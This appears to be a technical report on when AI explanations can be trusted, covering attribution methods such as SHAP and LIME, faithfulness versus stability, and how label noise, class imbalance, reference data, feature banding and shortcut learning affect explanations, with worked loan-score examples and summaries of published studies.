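# How Training Data, Model Robustness and Transparency Determine Whether an AI Explanation Can Be Trusted

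## What an AI explanation is and the ways it can be wrong

An AI explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. When a bank's system turns down a loan application, the explanation might be a list of the inputs that lowered the score, the scoring rule itself, or a few sentences of ordinary English. The field that produces and tests such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. Part of the demand for explanations comes from the law. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the EU's data protection regulation as laws that require automated decisions to come with information about the reasoning behind them.

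In this report, a model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as an applicant's finances into a score or the pixels of a photograph into the label "wolf". Developers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs match the training data, a collection of past examples with known answers. Anyone can read a finished rule that has two numbers, but some rules have several billion, which is too many for anyone to read.

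Explanations come from three sources. The first is a separate method that someone applies to the finished model, often by feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. This produces a post hoc explanation. The second is the model itself, if it is simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a handful of weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The third is the reasons a language model writes out, either after its answer or before it, in what is called a chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such text can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

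### How attribution methods produce their scores

The most common post hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Suppose a loan score is 3 × income + 1 × savings, with both inputs measured from the average, so that an average applicant scores 0. An applicant whose income is 2 units below average and whose savings are 1 unit above scores 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. Income contributed −6 and savings contributed +1, which add up to the score.

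SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gives the same numbers in more steps, but it also works when the formula is too complicated to take apart. It starts from a base value, the model's expected output when no feature of the applicant is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. If income comes first, the expected output drops from 0 to −6, and savings then raise it to −5. If savings come first, they raise it from 0 to +1, and income then lowers it to −5. In both orders, income contributes −6 and savings contribute +1.

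The order matters when features interact. Suppose the lender adds a term, income × savings, to the formula, and the applicant's score becomes −7. If income is revealed first, it moves the score by −6 and savings move it by −1. If savings are revealed first, they move the score by +1 and income moves it by −8. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives income −7 and savings 0. The zero is correct, but it is the average of +1 and −1 and doesn't mean that savings played no part.

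For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, S runs over every set of features that leaves i out, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. These are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of splitting an output into a sum of feature scores meets three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never drops when its effect on the model grows.

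The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so software often estimates the sum from a sample. Most models also cannot take a blank for a feature that is "not known", so SHAP fills the gap with values from a reference data set, usually assuming that the features are independent. The choice of reference data changes the attributions. If the reference group's average income were 1 unit lower, the applicant would be only 1 unit below average, so the attribution for income would halve to −3 and the base value would fall from 0 to −3, although the model and the score of −5 would stay the same.

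LIME works differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps:

1. Make many variants of the input, for a text by deleting random words and for an image by greying out random patches.
2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that lie closest to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many features it may use.

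The weights of the small model are the explanation. Fitting one to applicants close to the one above would give weights of exactly 3 and 1, because the loan score is already a linear formula. Most models are not linear, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Gradient maps, also known as saliency maps, are used mostly for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network. For a colour image, the method keeps the largest absolute value among the colour channels at each pixel. The resulting map is bright where a tiny change would move the score most. These raw maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular variant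 described in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), computes the gradients at a late layer instead and produces a coarser heatmap.

The gradient of the loan score is 3 for income and 1 for savings for every applicant. Two correct explanations of the same refusal can therefore give different numbers, either −6 and +1 or 3 and 1. The attributions −6 and +1 measure how far each input moved this applicant's score from the average, while the slopes 3 and 1 measure how much a further change in each input would change the score. An applicant who wants to know what to improve needs the slopes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of explanation separately because they capture different things.

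### Four questions about an explanation

An AI explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed, stable if it stays the same when nothing that matters has changed, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. The model itself can also be right or wrong about the world. Faithfulness, stability, plausibility and the model's correctness are separate properties, and having one does not guarantee any of the others.

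*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that the same property is called robustness in one paper, stability in another and even fidelity in a third. "Robustness" is the most confusing of these terms because it can refer to the explanation or to the model. Model robustness is how well a model's outputs hold up when inputs are slightly or deliberately altered, which is separate from the stability of an explanation.

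The gap between faithfulness and plausibility is the easiest to overlook. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case. The judge cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell whether the explanation was faithful would not have needed it.

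An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

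A faithful explanation can also describe a bad model, and this can help people see what is wrong with it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and ten of the students trusted the model. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

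Test accuracy does not reliably expose such a model. In the same paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" scored 94% on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Its accuracy was only 57.3% on separately collected web pages about the two subjects. There is reasonable evidence that LIME's explanations were accurate in cases like this. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to simple text classifiers whose important words they already knew, it recovered more than 90% of those words.

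A feature can have a large attribution without causing the outcome or even correlating with it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target but still improve a model's predictions. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. A faithful attribution must therefore give the second sensor a large score, although its readings alone contain no information about the signal. It would be a mistake to conclude from that score that the model is broken or that the second sensor has detected something new about the signal.

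Stability is the property least connected to the others. Yeh and colleagues define an explanation's sensitivity as the largest change in its scores when the input moves by no more than a small set distance. An explanation that never changes, whatever the input, has the lowest possible sensitivity, and they call it vacuous. More recent measures have the same weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) computes the average drift Δ of an explanation under small realistic changes and scores its reliability as 1/(1 + Δ). A constant explanation does not drift under input noise, so it scores a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues therefore offer their index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

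An explanation can be the same for every loan applicant and still be correct, as the slopes 3 and 1 are. Scores of 1 and 1 for every applicant would be just as stable but wrong, so no measure of stability could distinguish the two explanations.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that most methods of the time were unstable, meaning they failed to give similar explanations for neighbouring inputs. When explanations differ in this way, the method may be at fault, or the model may really behave differently at those inputs, in which case faithful explanations have to differ too. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that the usual stability measures assume a smooth model and are problematic when the model is not smooth.

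### The deletion test

Since people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, researchers test it by experiment. In the basic deletion test, they remove the features that the explanation names and measure how much the prediction changes. If those features drove the output, removing them should make a large difference. In the loan example, "removing" a feature can mean setting it to the average. Setting income to the average raises the score from −5 to +1, which no longer supports refusal. Doing the same with savings lowers the score from −5 to −6, so an explanation that attributed the refusal to savings would fail the test.

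For some published scores built on this idea, lower is better, and for others, higher is better. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) delete pixels from most to least important, plot the model's probability for the class, and report the area under the curve. A good explanation makes the probability fall sharply early on, so a lower score is better. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing models, uses a measure called comprehensiveness. This is the size of the drop in probability when the words named by the explanation are removed, so a higher score is better. Its companion measure, sufficiency, checks whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept.

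Yeh and colleagues measure this with a single number, infidelity. They alter the input, compute the change in output that the attributions imply, subtract the actual change, square the gap, and average over many alterations. For the applicant above, the slopes imply that removing the income shortfall of −2 makes a difference of 3 × (−2) = −6. The actual difference is −5 − 1 = −6, so the gap is zero. The constant explanation of 1 and 1 implies a difference of −2, which gives a squared gap of 16, so infidelity reveals a fault that stability scores cannot detect.

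All such tests measure faithfulness only indirectly. They rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Deletion tests have a particular weakness, because an input with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

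### NIST's four principles

The NIST report arrives at a similar set of distinctions from the side of standards. Phillips and colleagues propose that a system which is meant to be explainable should meet four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output.
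- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could satisfy it with nonsense. Explanation accuracy means the same thing as faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct. An explanation can be a true or false account of how the system reached its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They also accept that accuracy and meaningfulness are in tension. A short explanation may suit a lay reader but leave out most of the process, while a complete one may be useful only to experts. They do not list stability as a separate principle.

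The other principles assume that the question was suitable for the system, and the knowledge limits principle makes this an explicit requirement. The report gives the example of a bird species classifier, which should answer that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when given a blurred picture of a bird. Attribution methods don't include this check. SHAP's scores add up to the output for any input the model accepts, so if the classifier labelled the apple a robin, the user would still get a complete and orderly explanation of why. Phillips and colleagues knew of little work on testing whether systems recognise their limits, so their review of evaluation methods leaves the principle out.

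### What surveys say about data, robustness and transparency

Surveys of the field commonly tie trustworthy explanations to good training data, a robust model and a transparent decision process. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) reviewed 410 articles from January 2016 to October 2022 and organized the subject along four axes: explaining the data, explaining the model, post hoc explanation, and assessing explanations. These axes follow the order in which developers build a system, rightly starting with data. In the introduction, they list robustness, fairness and interpretability among the factors that contribute to a model's trustworthiness, with citations but no estimate of how much any factor matters. They also caution that a heatmap method such as Grad-CAM does not guarantee that a network is fit for medical diagnosis, and they call XAI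 tools essential but insufficient.

Later surveys make the link to transparency more boldly. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, count documentation of the data sets, including how people collected and labelled them, as part of transparency. They reason that an explainable system is transparent and that "therefore, the model is trusted". The husky experiment is a counterexample, because the explanation rightly lowered trust in the model. Mersha, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than two hundred studies. They list large and complex training data among the causes of opacity and describe transparency as crucial for trustworthiness, but the effect they cite is on people's willingness to trust a system, not on whether the system deserves that trust. They also report that the field has no universally accepted benchmarks for explainability.

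When they introduce their subject, these surveys assert the three dependencies without measuring them. In February 2026, Sengupta and colleagues wrote that the reliability of explanations under realistic changes "remains largely unmeasured". The assertions are also too broad to test as they stand, because "trustworthy" combines the four questions. The way the methods work suggests more specific ways each factor could affect an explanation. Each entry below is a possibility that needs evidence.

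| Factor | Is the explanation faithful? | Is it stable? | Is it plausible? | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poor reference data can distort SHAP's values for withheld features | Retraining on a different sample can change the model, and its explanation with it | A shortcut can look absurd, like snow, or pass for a sensible reason | Label noise, imbalance and shortcuts can put a wrong rule into the model |
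| Model robustness | A simple local fit such as LIME's matches a sharply bending model badly | Attributions can jump where the model's outputs jump | No obvious route | A model that fails on slightly altered inputs is wrong about those inputs |
| Transparency | In a readable model the explanation is the model | Reading the model directly avoids the sampling noise of post hoc methods, but not changes from retraining | Readers can follow the reasons, which may make bad ones convincing too | No direct effect, though errors become easier to find |

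## Checking the training data for errors and imbalance

Training data affect an explanation in two ways. First, changing the examples or labels changes the rule the model learns, and a faithful explanation has to describe that rule, good or bad. Second, some explanation methods use the training data directly. SHAP usually takes its reference data from the training data, and LIME uses statistics of the training data to make variants of a table row. As the loan example showed, a different reference group can halve an attribution even if the model stays the same.

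The two routes call for different repairs. If the model has learned a bad rule from wrong labels, the explanation may describe that rule correctly, and only retraining will help. Recomputing the explanation with suitable data is enough when the reference data are the problem, since the model itself may be sound.

### Label noise and the deletion score

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2024) defines the label noise rate η as the probability that an example's true label is replaced with a wrong one. Earlier work cited in the paper attributes 26% of all bugs in deep learning systems to the data, more than to any other source.

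Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023), in *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, measured how wrong training labels affect explanations of graph neural networks. These networks classify structures made of points and links, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. They trained two kinds of network, GCN and GIN, on two real and two synthetic data sets after replacing a set share of the training labels with wrong ones. Two explainers, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, then marked the parts of each test graph that counted most towards the prediction. An explanation scored higher if deleting those parts caused a bigger drop in the predicted class's probability.

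Label errors seemed to make the explanations worse well before they reduced accuracy. MUTAG is a set of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. With 25% of its training labels wrong, GCN's accuracy fell from 0.818 to 0.768, but GNNExplainer's deletion score fell from 0.375 to 0.142. On BA-2motifs, a synthetic set of graphs classified by which of two small shapes they contain, GIN's accuracy rose from 0.980 to 0.990 while the score fell from 0.486 to 0.205. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a robust model does not guarantee faithful explanations.

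These scores are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. The score is a difference between two probabilities, so it also falls when the model is merely less confident. Suppose a network trained on clean labels gives a graph a probability of 0.98 for its class, and 0.50 once the shape that identifies the class is removed, for a score of 0.48. If a quarter of the training labels are flipped, only about 74% of the labels on graphs with that shape still match the original class. A network that learns those frequencies gives 0.74 with the shape and still gives 0.50 without it. The score halves to 0.24, although the explainer marked the right shape both times. Accuracy doesn't change, because 0.74 is still more than half.

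Flipping a share η of the labels in a two-class data set turns a probability p into η + (1 − 2η)p. This multiplies the size of every difference between two probabilities by |1 − 2η|. The last column below shows the clean score for GIN and GNNExplainer on BA-2motifs multiplied by this factor.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Measured deletion score | Score expected from lower confidence alone |
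|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| 25% | 0.990 | 0.205 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.505 | −0.002 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.477 | 0.486 |

The calculation assumes that the network learns the label frequencies exactly. Real networks only approximate them, but the calculation still comes close to the measured scores at every noise level. On MUTAG, it predicts that the score will halve from 0.375 to 0.188. The measured score was 0.142, so the calculation accounts for about four fifths of the fall. The rest could be a real loss of faithfulness, though much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

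Confidence cannot fully explain some results. With PGExplainer and GIN on the other synthetic set, the score fell from 0.281 to 0.022 at 25% noise, whereas halving it would have left about 0.14. But label noise may not be the cause of this drop either. PGExplainer also scored only 0.051 when every label was flipped, which in a two-class data set just swaps the class names and leaves the data as consistent as before. It evidently could fail on this network without any noise.

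Zhong and colleagues saw part of the problem, noting that noise lowers the predicted probabilities even where the answers stay correct. They suggest that this may be the main reason the score falls while accuracy does not. They also reject a companion score, in which only the marked parts remain and lower is better, because ambiguous labels push it towards zero regardless of which parts the explainer marks. The same objection applies to the deletion score.

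The paper also shows which atoms PGExplainer marked on one molecule, number 717. A group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms (NO2) is a key feature of mutagenic molecules. PGExplainer missed this group when half the training labels were wrong and found it when all of them were. A picture like this is better evidence than a score because, unlike a score, it does not shrink with the model's confidence. But it covers only one molecule, and labels that are half wrong contain no information about the class. The networks' accuracy on MUTAG was then between 53% and 58%. A model trained on such labels may not use the NO2 group at all, and an explanation that omits the group would then be faithful. When all the labels were wrong, the model did use the group, but to reach the wrong answer.

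The effect on the content of explanations is clearer when the inputs are noisy. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added irrelevant noise columns to several data sets, retrained the models and computed SHAP values for groups of 50 test cases. The attributions stayed mostly on the real features when the model was sure of its answer, but shifted substantially towards the noise when it was uncertain because it had learned too little about such cases. Those attributions may still describe the model accurately, since a model can come to rely on random columns. But when a model is uncertain about a case, readers have reason to doubt that the listed features mean anything outside the model.

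### Finding the wrong labels

Explanations do not reliably reveal wrong training labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. Its test accuracy was 88%, against 94% for one trained on correct labels. They then compared attribution maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the wrong label for that image and one with the right label. On a visual similarity index where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried, including LIME, SHAP and gradient maps.

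The maps may still have been faithful. A heatmap shows which pixels counted, and the pixels of a bird's head can count towards "bird" in one model and towards "dog" in another. Visual similarity is also a crude measure, because two maps can look alike to a person even when their pixel rankings are almost unrelated. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues used pictures of clothing to compare gradient maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from a network trained on handwritten digits. The maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only about 0.001.

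The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. Participants saw the images, the predictions and the attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three attribution methods tested. But they overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as their reason, and hardly used the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may depend on the task, since most people can tell a beagle from a pug. A loan officer cannot tell from an application that a prediction of "will default" is wrong, and so would have neither recognizable errors nor useful maps to go by.

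Some researchers are more hopeful about attributions. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) bases a data-cleaning method on the hypothesis that noisy examples have unusual attribution patterns, because the model must use irrelevant features to fit them. The two positions are compatible, since a program can compare the numerical patterns of thousands of examples, while a person looks at one picture at a time.

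Methods that rank training examples directly have better evidence behind them. One such method uses self-influence, which estimates how much training on an example changes the model's error on that example. Mislabelled examples tend to score high because other examples contradict their labels, so the model can fit them only by memorising them. In a small trial, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled example, compared with about half in a random order. They call for much more testing before anyone relies on self-influence.

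Two studies tested how well such rankings find wrong labels. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) trained a network on 45,000 small photographs with 20% label noise. In the top tenth of the ranking produced by the best variant of one method, 78.1% of the labels were wrong. That tenth contained about 3,500 of the roughly 9,000 errors, along with almost 1,000 correct labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) examined real mistakes by human annotators. Wrong labels made up 39.7% of the examples but 94.4% of the 100 that contributed most to a measure of memorisation. Both results support using a ranking to decide which labels people should check first, but not deleting every example near the top or assuming that the remaining labels are correct.

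In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) use a related method that starts from a particular mistake and traces the prediction back to regions of specific training images. They report that this identifies harmful examples behind misclassifications.

### Class imbalance and synthetic examples

A model can learn very little about a class with few examples, even if every label is correct. Shah and colleagues call a split of 60 to 40 moderate imbalance and a split of 75 to 25 or more severe. They trained models on imbalanced data to predict faulty software changes, and Grad-CAM showed that the models focused on irrelevant tokens. As in the example of the husky and the snow, the explanation may have accurately described a poor model.

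A common remedy is SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rarer class by blending real ones that lie close together. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested what this does to explanations. They needed a number for stability, and they devised the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability, or CIES. For a single case, the steps are:

1. Make 20 copies of the case and add small random noise to the numerical features, typically about 3% of each value.
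2. Compute the attributions for the original and for every copy.
3. Rank the features by the size of their original attributions and give the feature at rank r a weight proportional to 1/r, so that the top feature counts twice as much as the second.
4. Average the weighted changes in the attributions over the copies.
5. Divide by the weighted size of the original attributions and subtract the result from 1, with 0 as the lowest possible score.

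As a formula,

CIES = max(0, 1 − D / Σ wⱼ|φⱼ(x)|)

where φⱼ(x) is the original attribution of feature j, wⱼ is its weight, and D is the average of Σ wⱼ|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)| over the noisy copies x′.

For the loan applicant with attributions of −6 and +1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the weighted size is 13/3. In a copy where both inputs are 3% larger, the attributions become −6.18 and +1.03, the weighted change is 0.13, and the score is 0.97. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a simple formula scores below 1 because its attributions rightly change with the inputs. A constant explanation would score 1, so CIES, like other stability measures, can reward an explanation that ignores the inputs.

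Văduva and colleagues trained four kinds of tree-based model on three business data sets, with and without SMOTE, and averaged CIES over 100 test cases each time. The table shows some of the results. F1 combines the share of rarer-class cases that a model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

| Data set | Model | F1 without and with SMOTE | CIES without and with SMOTE |
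|---|---|---|---|
| Staff attrition | LightGBM | 0.375, 0.448 | 0.936, 0.700 |
| Staff attrition | Random forest | 0.172, 0.333 | 0.936, 0.772 |
| Staff attrition | CatBoost | 0.333, 0.394 | 0.961, 0.867 |
| Credit risk | XGBoost | 0.604, 0.615 | 0.894, 0.910 |
| Customer churn | Random forest | 0.597, 0.591 | 0.954, 0.955 |

SMOTE lowered stability in nine of the 12 pairs of model and data set and raised it in three. The largest falls were on the staff attrition data, the most imbalanced set, in which 16.1% of 1,470 employees had left. Some individual explanations on that set scored 0 with LightGBM and SMOTE. The figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but they show the same pattern.

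The attrition results suggest that unstable explanations after SMOTE can be correct descriptions of an unstable model. Văduva and colleagues used a version of SHAP that computes exact Shapley values for trees, so sampling noise in the explainer cannot be the cause. The retrained model itself must respond more sharply to small changes. They found that CIES partly measures how steady the model's predictions are, which accounts for about 52% of the variation between cases for random forests and about 11% for LightGBM.

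The high scores without SMOTE are also less reassuring than they look. Answering "stays" for every employee would be right about 84% of the time, and the random forest's accuracy was 83.7%. With an F1 of 0.172, it found few of the people who left. A model that barely responds to its inputs has stable explanations almost automatically. SMOTE made the model more useful but its explanations more changeable. A manager who wants to know why a particular employee might leave is probably better off with the model trained with SMOTE, provided someone checks that the reasons given for that employee hold up under small changes.

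Predictive performance is a poor guide to such differences in explanation quality. Văduva and colleagues found no systematic relationship between F1 and CIES. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a feature-removal method on 32 data sets and similarly found that better-performing models did not always have better explanations. The complexity of the data and the distributions of the features seemed to matter more.

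### The reference data behind SHAP

The second route begins with the choice of reference data, which users of an explanation seldom see. SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 random training examples. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether 100 examples are enough, using a small neural network that predicted deaths among intensive care patients. For each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000, they drew 100 random reference sets and recomputed the SHAP values for the same 13,476 admissions with each set.

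The explanations changed from one sample of reference examples to another, even though the model and the patients stayed the same. The variance of the attributions for age, summed over all the admissions, was 153.31 with 100 reference examples and 11.21 with 1,000. The overall ranking of the variables stabilized more slowly. On a scale where 1 means the same order every time, agreement between rankings rose only from 0.432 to 0.644. A coarser measure, based on whether variables stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. Variables at the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle. It is therefore reasonable to rely on SHAP to identify which variables matter most in a model like this one, but not to determine whether a variable ranks ninth or eleventh. The study covers one data set and one type of model, so the right sample size may differ elsewhere. Computing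 time grows in proportion to the sample size, which limits how large a sample users can choose.

A larger sample does not help if it represents the wrong comparison group. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) makes this argument for medical data, where patients with the outcome are usually a small minority. An unbalanced reference set gives SHAP a low base value, which probably leads it to overestimate the attributions for those patients. The paper proposes using a balanced set instead. For example, if a patient's predicted risk of death is 0.60 and the reference set is typical patients with an average predicted risk of 0.09, the attributions must add up to 0.51. With a balanced reference set averaging 0.40, they add up to 0.20.

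Both sets of numbers are correct, but for different comparisons, so "overestimate" is too strong a word for the difference between them. A doctor who wants to know why a patient is at more risk than most needs a comparison with typical patients. The balanced set shows how the patient differs from a group in which half of the people died. The numbers mislead readers who assume the software made one comparison when it made the other.

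### How the features were prepared

Before training, developers often simplify features, for instance by grouping ages into bands or merging small categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed how much this can change an explanation in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an attribution of size 0.99. Without changing the model, they then sorted ages into 12 bands and replaced each age with the median of its band. The attribution shrank to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. When they retrained the model on banded data in other tests, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. On a second task, predicting public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories brought the importance of race close to zero.

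Hwang and colleagues describe how a lender worried about an age discrimination lawsuit could look for age bands that make age seem unimportant. They automated the search, and the altered attributions still added up to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. An auditor who only checked that the sum matched the decision would usually miss the manipulation.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated the idea with a control that earlier work lacked. Patel trained a random forest on older census data, froze it, and then replaced the ages of 120 people with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bands, which had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. SHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so their results vary slightly between runs. Patel measured this variation first and counted a change as an effect of banding only if it was larger.

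SHAP's attribution for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its rerun noise across the six conditions, while LIME's change exceeded its rerun noise in only two. The model's predictions changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. In each condition, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP attribution for age but no change in the prediction. Checking that a model still gives the same answers after a change in data preparation therefore doesn't show whether its explanations have stayed the same.

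Patel also proved that using SHAP to explain the frozen model behind the banding step gives exactly the same numbers as using it to explain the original model for a person with a rounded age, against reference data with rounded ages. With three bands of equal width, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone younger than about 41, so a 40-year-old's explanation should change. LIME's smaller response doesn't make it more reliable, because its rerun noise was more than six times as large as SHAP's, which could hide a real effect, and a straight-line fit may smooth over the steps between bands.

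The rankings were much steadier than in the earlier study. The three most important features were typically the same before and after banding, and the order of all 12 features hardly changed. But Patel reports medians, while the shift of 20 places is an extreme case, possible only because Hwang and colleagues ranked every category of a feature as a separate column. Patel's test also covers only one feature and one model. The safest reading is that the top three features usually stay the same after banding, but the measured importance of age depends on how the data is prepared, and individual cases can be much worse than the median.

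### Which checks to run

The simplest way to check the labels is to have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original answers. If they disagree with 20 of 200 labels, the noise rate is probably between 6% and 15%. This sample estimates the noise rate but finds few of the errors, so the next step is to rank the examples by self-influence or a similar measure and review the highest-ranked first. If the noise is substantial, a low deletion score may only reflect the model's low confidence. Scoring randomly chosen features on the same model gives a fairer baseline, because the low confidence affects both scores.

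Reviewers can check class balance in a few minutes by comparing the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and by looking at the results for each class separately. This can expose a model that has learned almost nothing about the rarer class. Its explanations for that class may be faithful to the model but still useless. If the developers added synthetic examples, reviewers can also measure how stable the explanations are with and without them, looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

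A reviewer can check who is in the reference sample and whether that is the comparison the reader has in mind. The reviewer can then run the explainer again with nothing changed, and again with a fresh reference sample of the same size. Differences between runs show how much of an attribution is sampling noise, and any feature whose rank changes cannot be ranked reliably. Where the data contain bands or merged categories, the reviewer can repeat the explanation with the original values if the model accepts them. If a sensitive feature such as age or race becomes much more important in the repeat, the data preparation was partly hiding it. None of these checks would catch a shortcut such as identifying wolves by the snow behind them, because every label is right and the classes can be perfectly balanced.

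## Checking the training data for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like the snow behind the wolves. Relying on one is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

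### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples, so it can learn any feature that separates the answers, and neural networks tend to learn the simplest one. Delzer and Bender (2026) demonstrated this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* with microscope images of tissue, some of it containing breast cancer metastases. The images came from two hospitals, and those from one were pinker. Delzer and Bender selected them so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. A model could therefore be right 98% of the time using colour alone. Only 16 of the 800 training images were exceptions, few enough for a network to memorise.

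The network they trained scored 99.0% on validation images, which developers hold back to compare versions of a model. Those images had the same 98% pattern as the training images. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, accuracy was 55.3%, where relying on colour alone would give 50%. Accuracy on the worst combination was 9.2%. Developers usually make their test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test data contains the same shortcut and the score stays high.

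Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. Delzer and Bender trained another network to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones. The correct sign is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The network scored 84.5% on an ordinary test set but only 48.1% on the combination of size and stage it classified least accurately.

### The horse that was a copyright tag

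*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case of a faithful explanation exposing a shortcut. It compares a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of image patches. Both models recognised horses with excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs.

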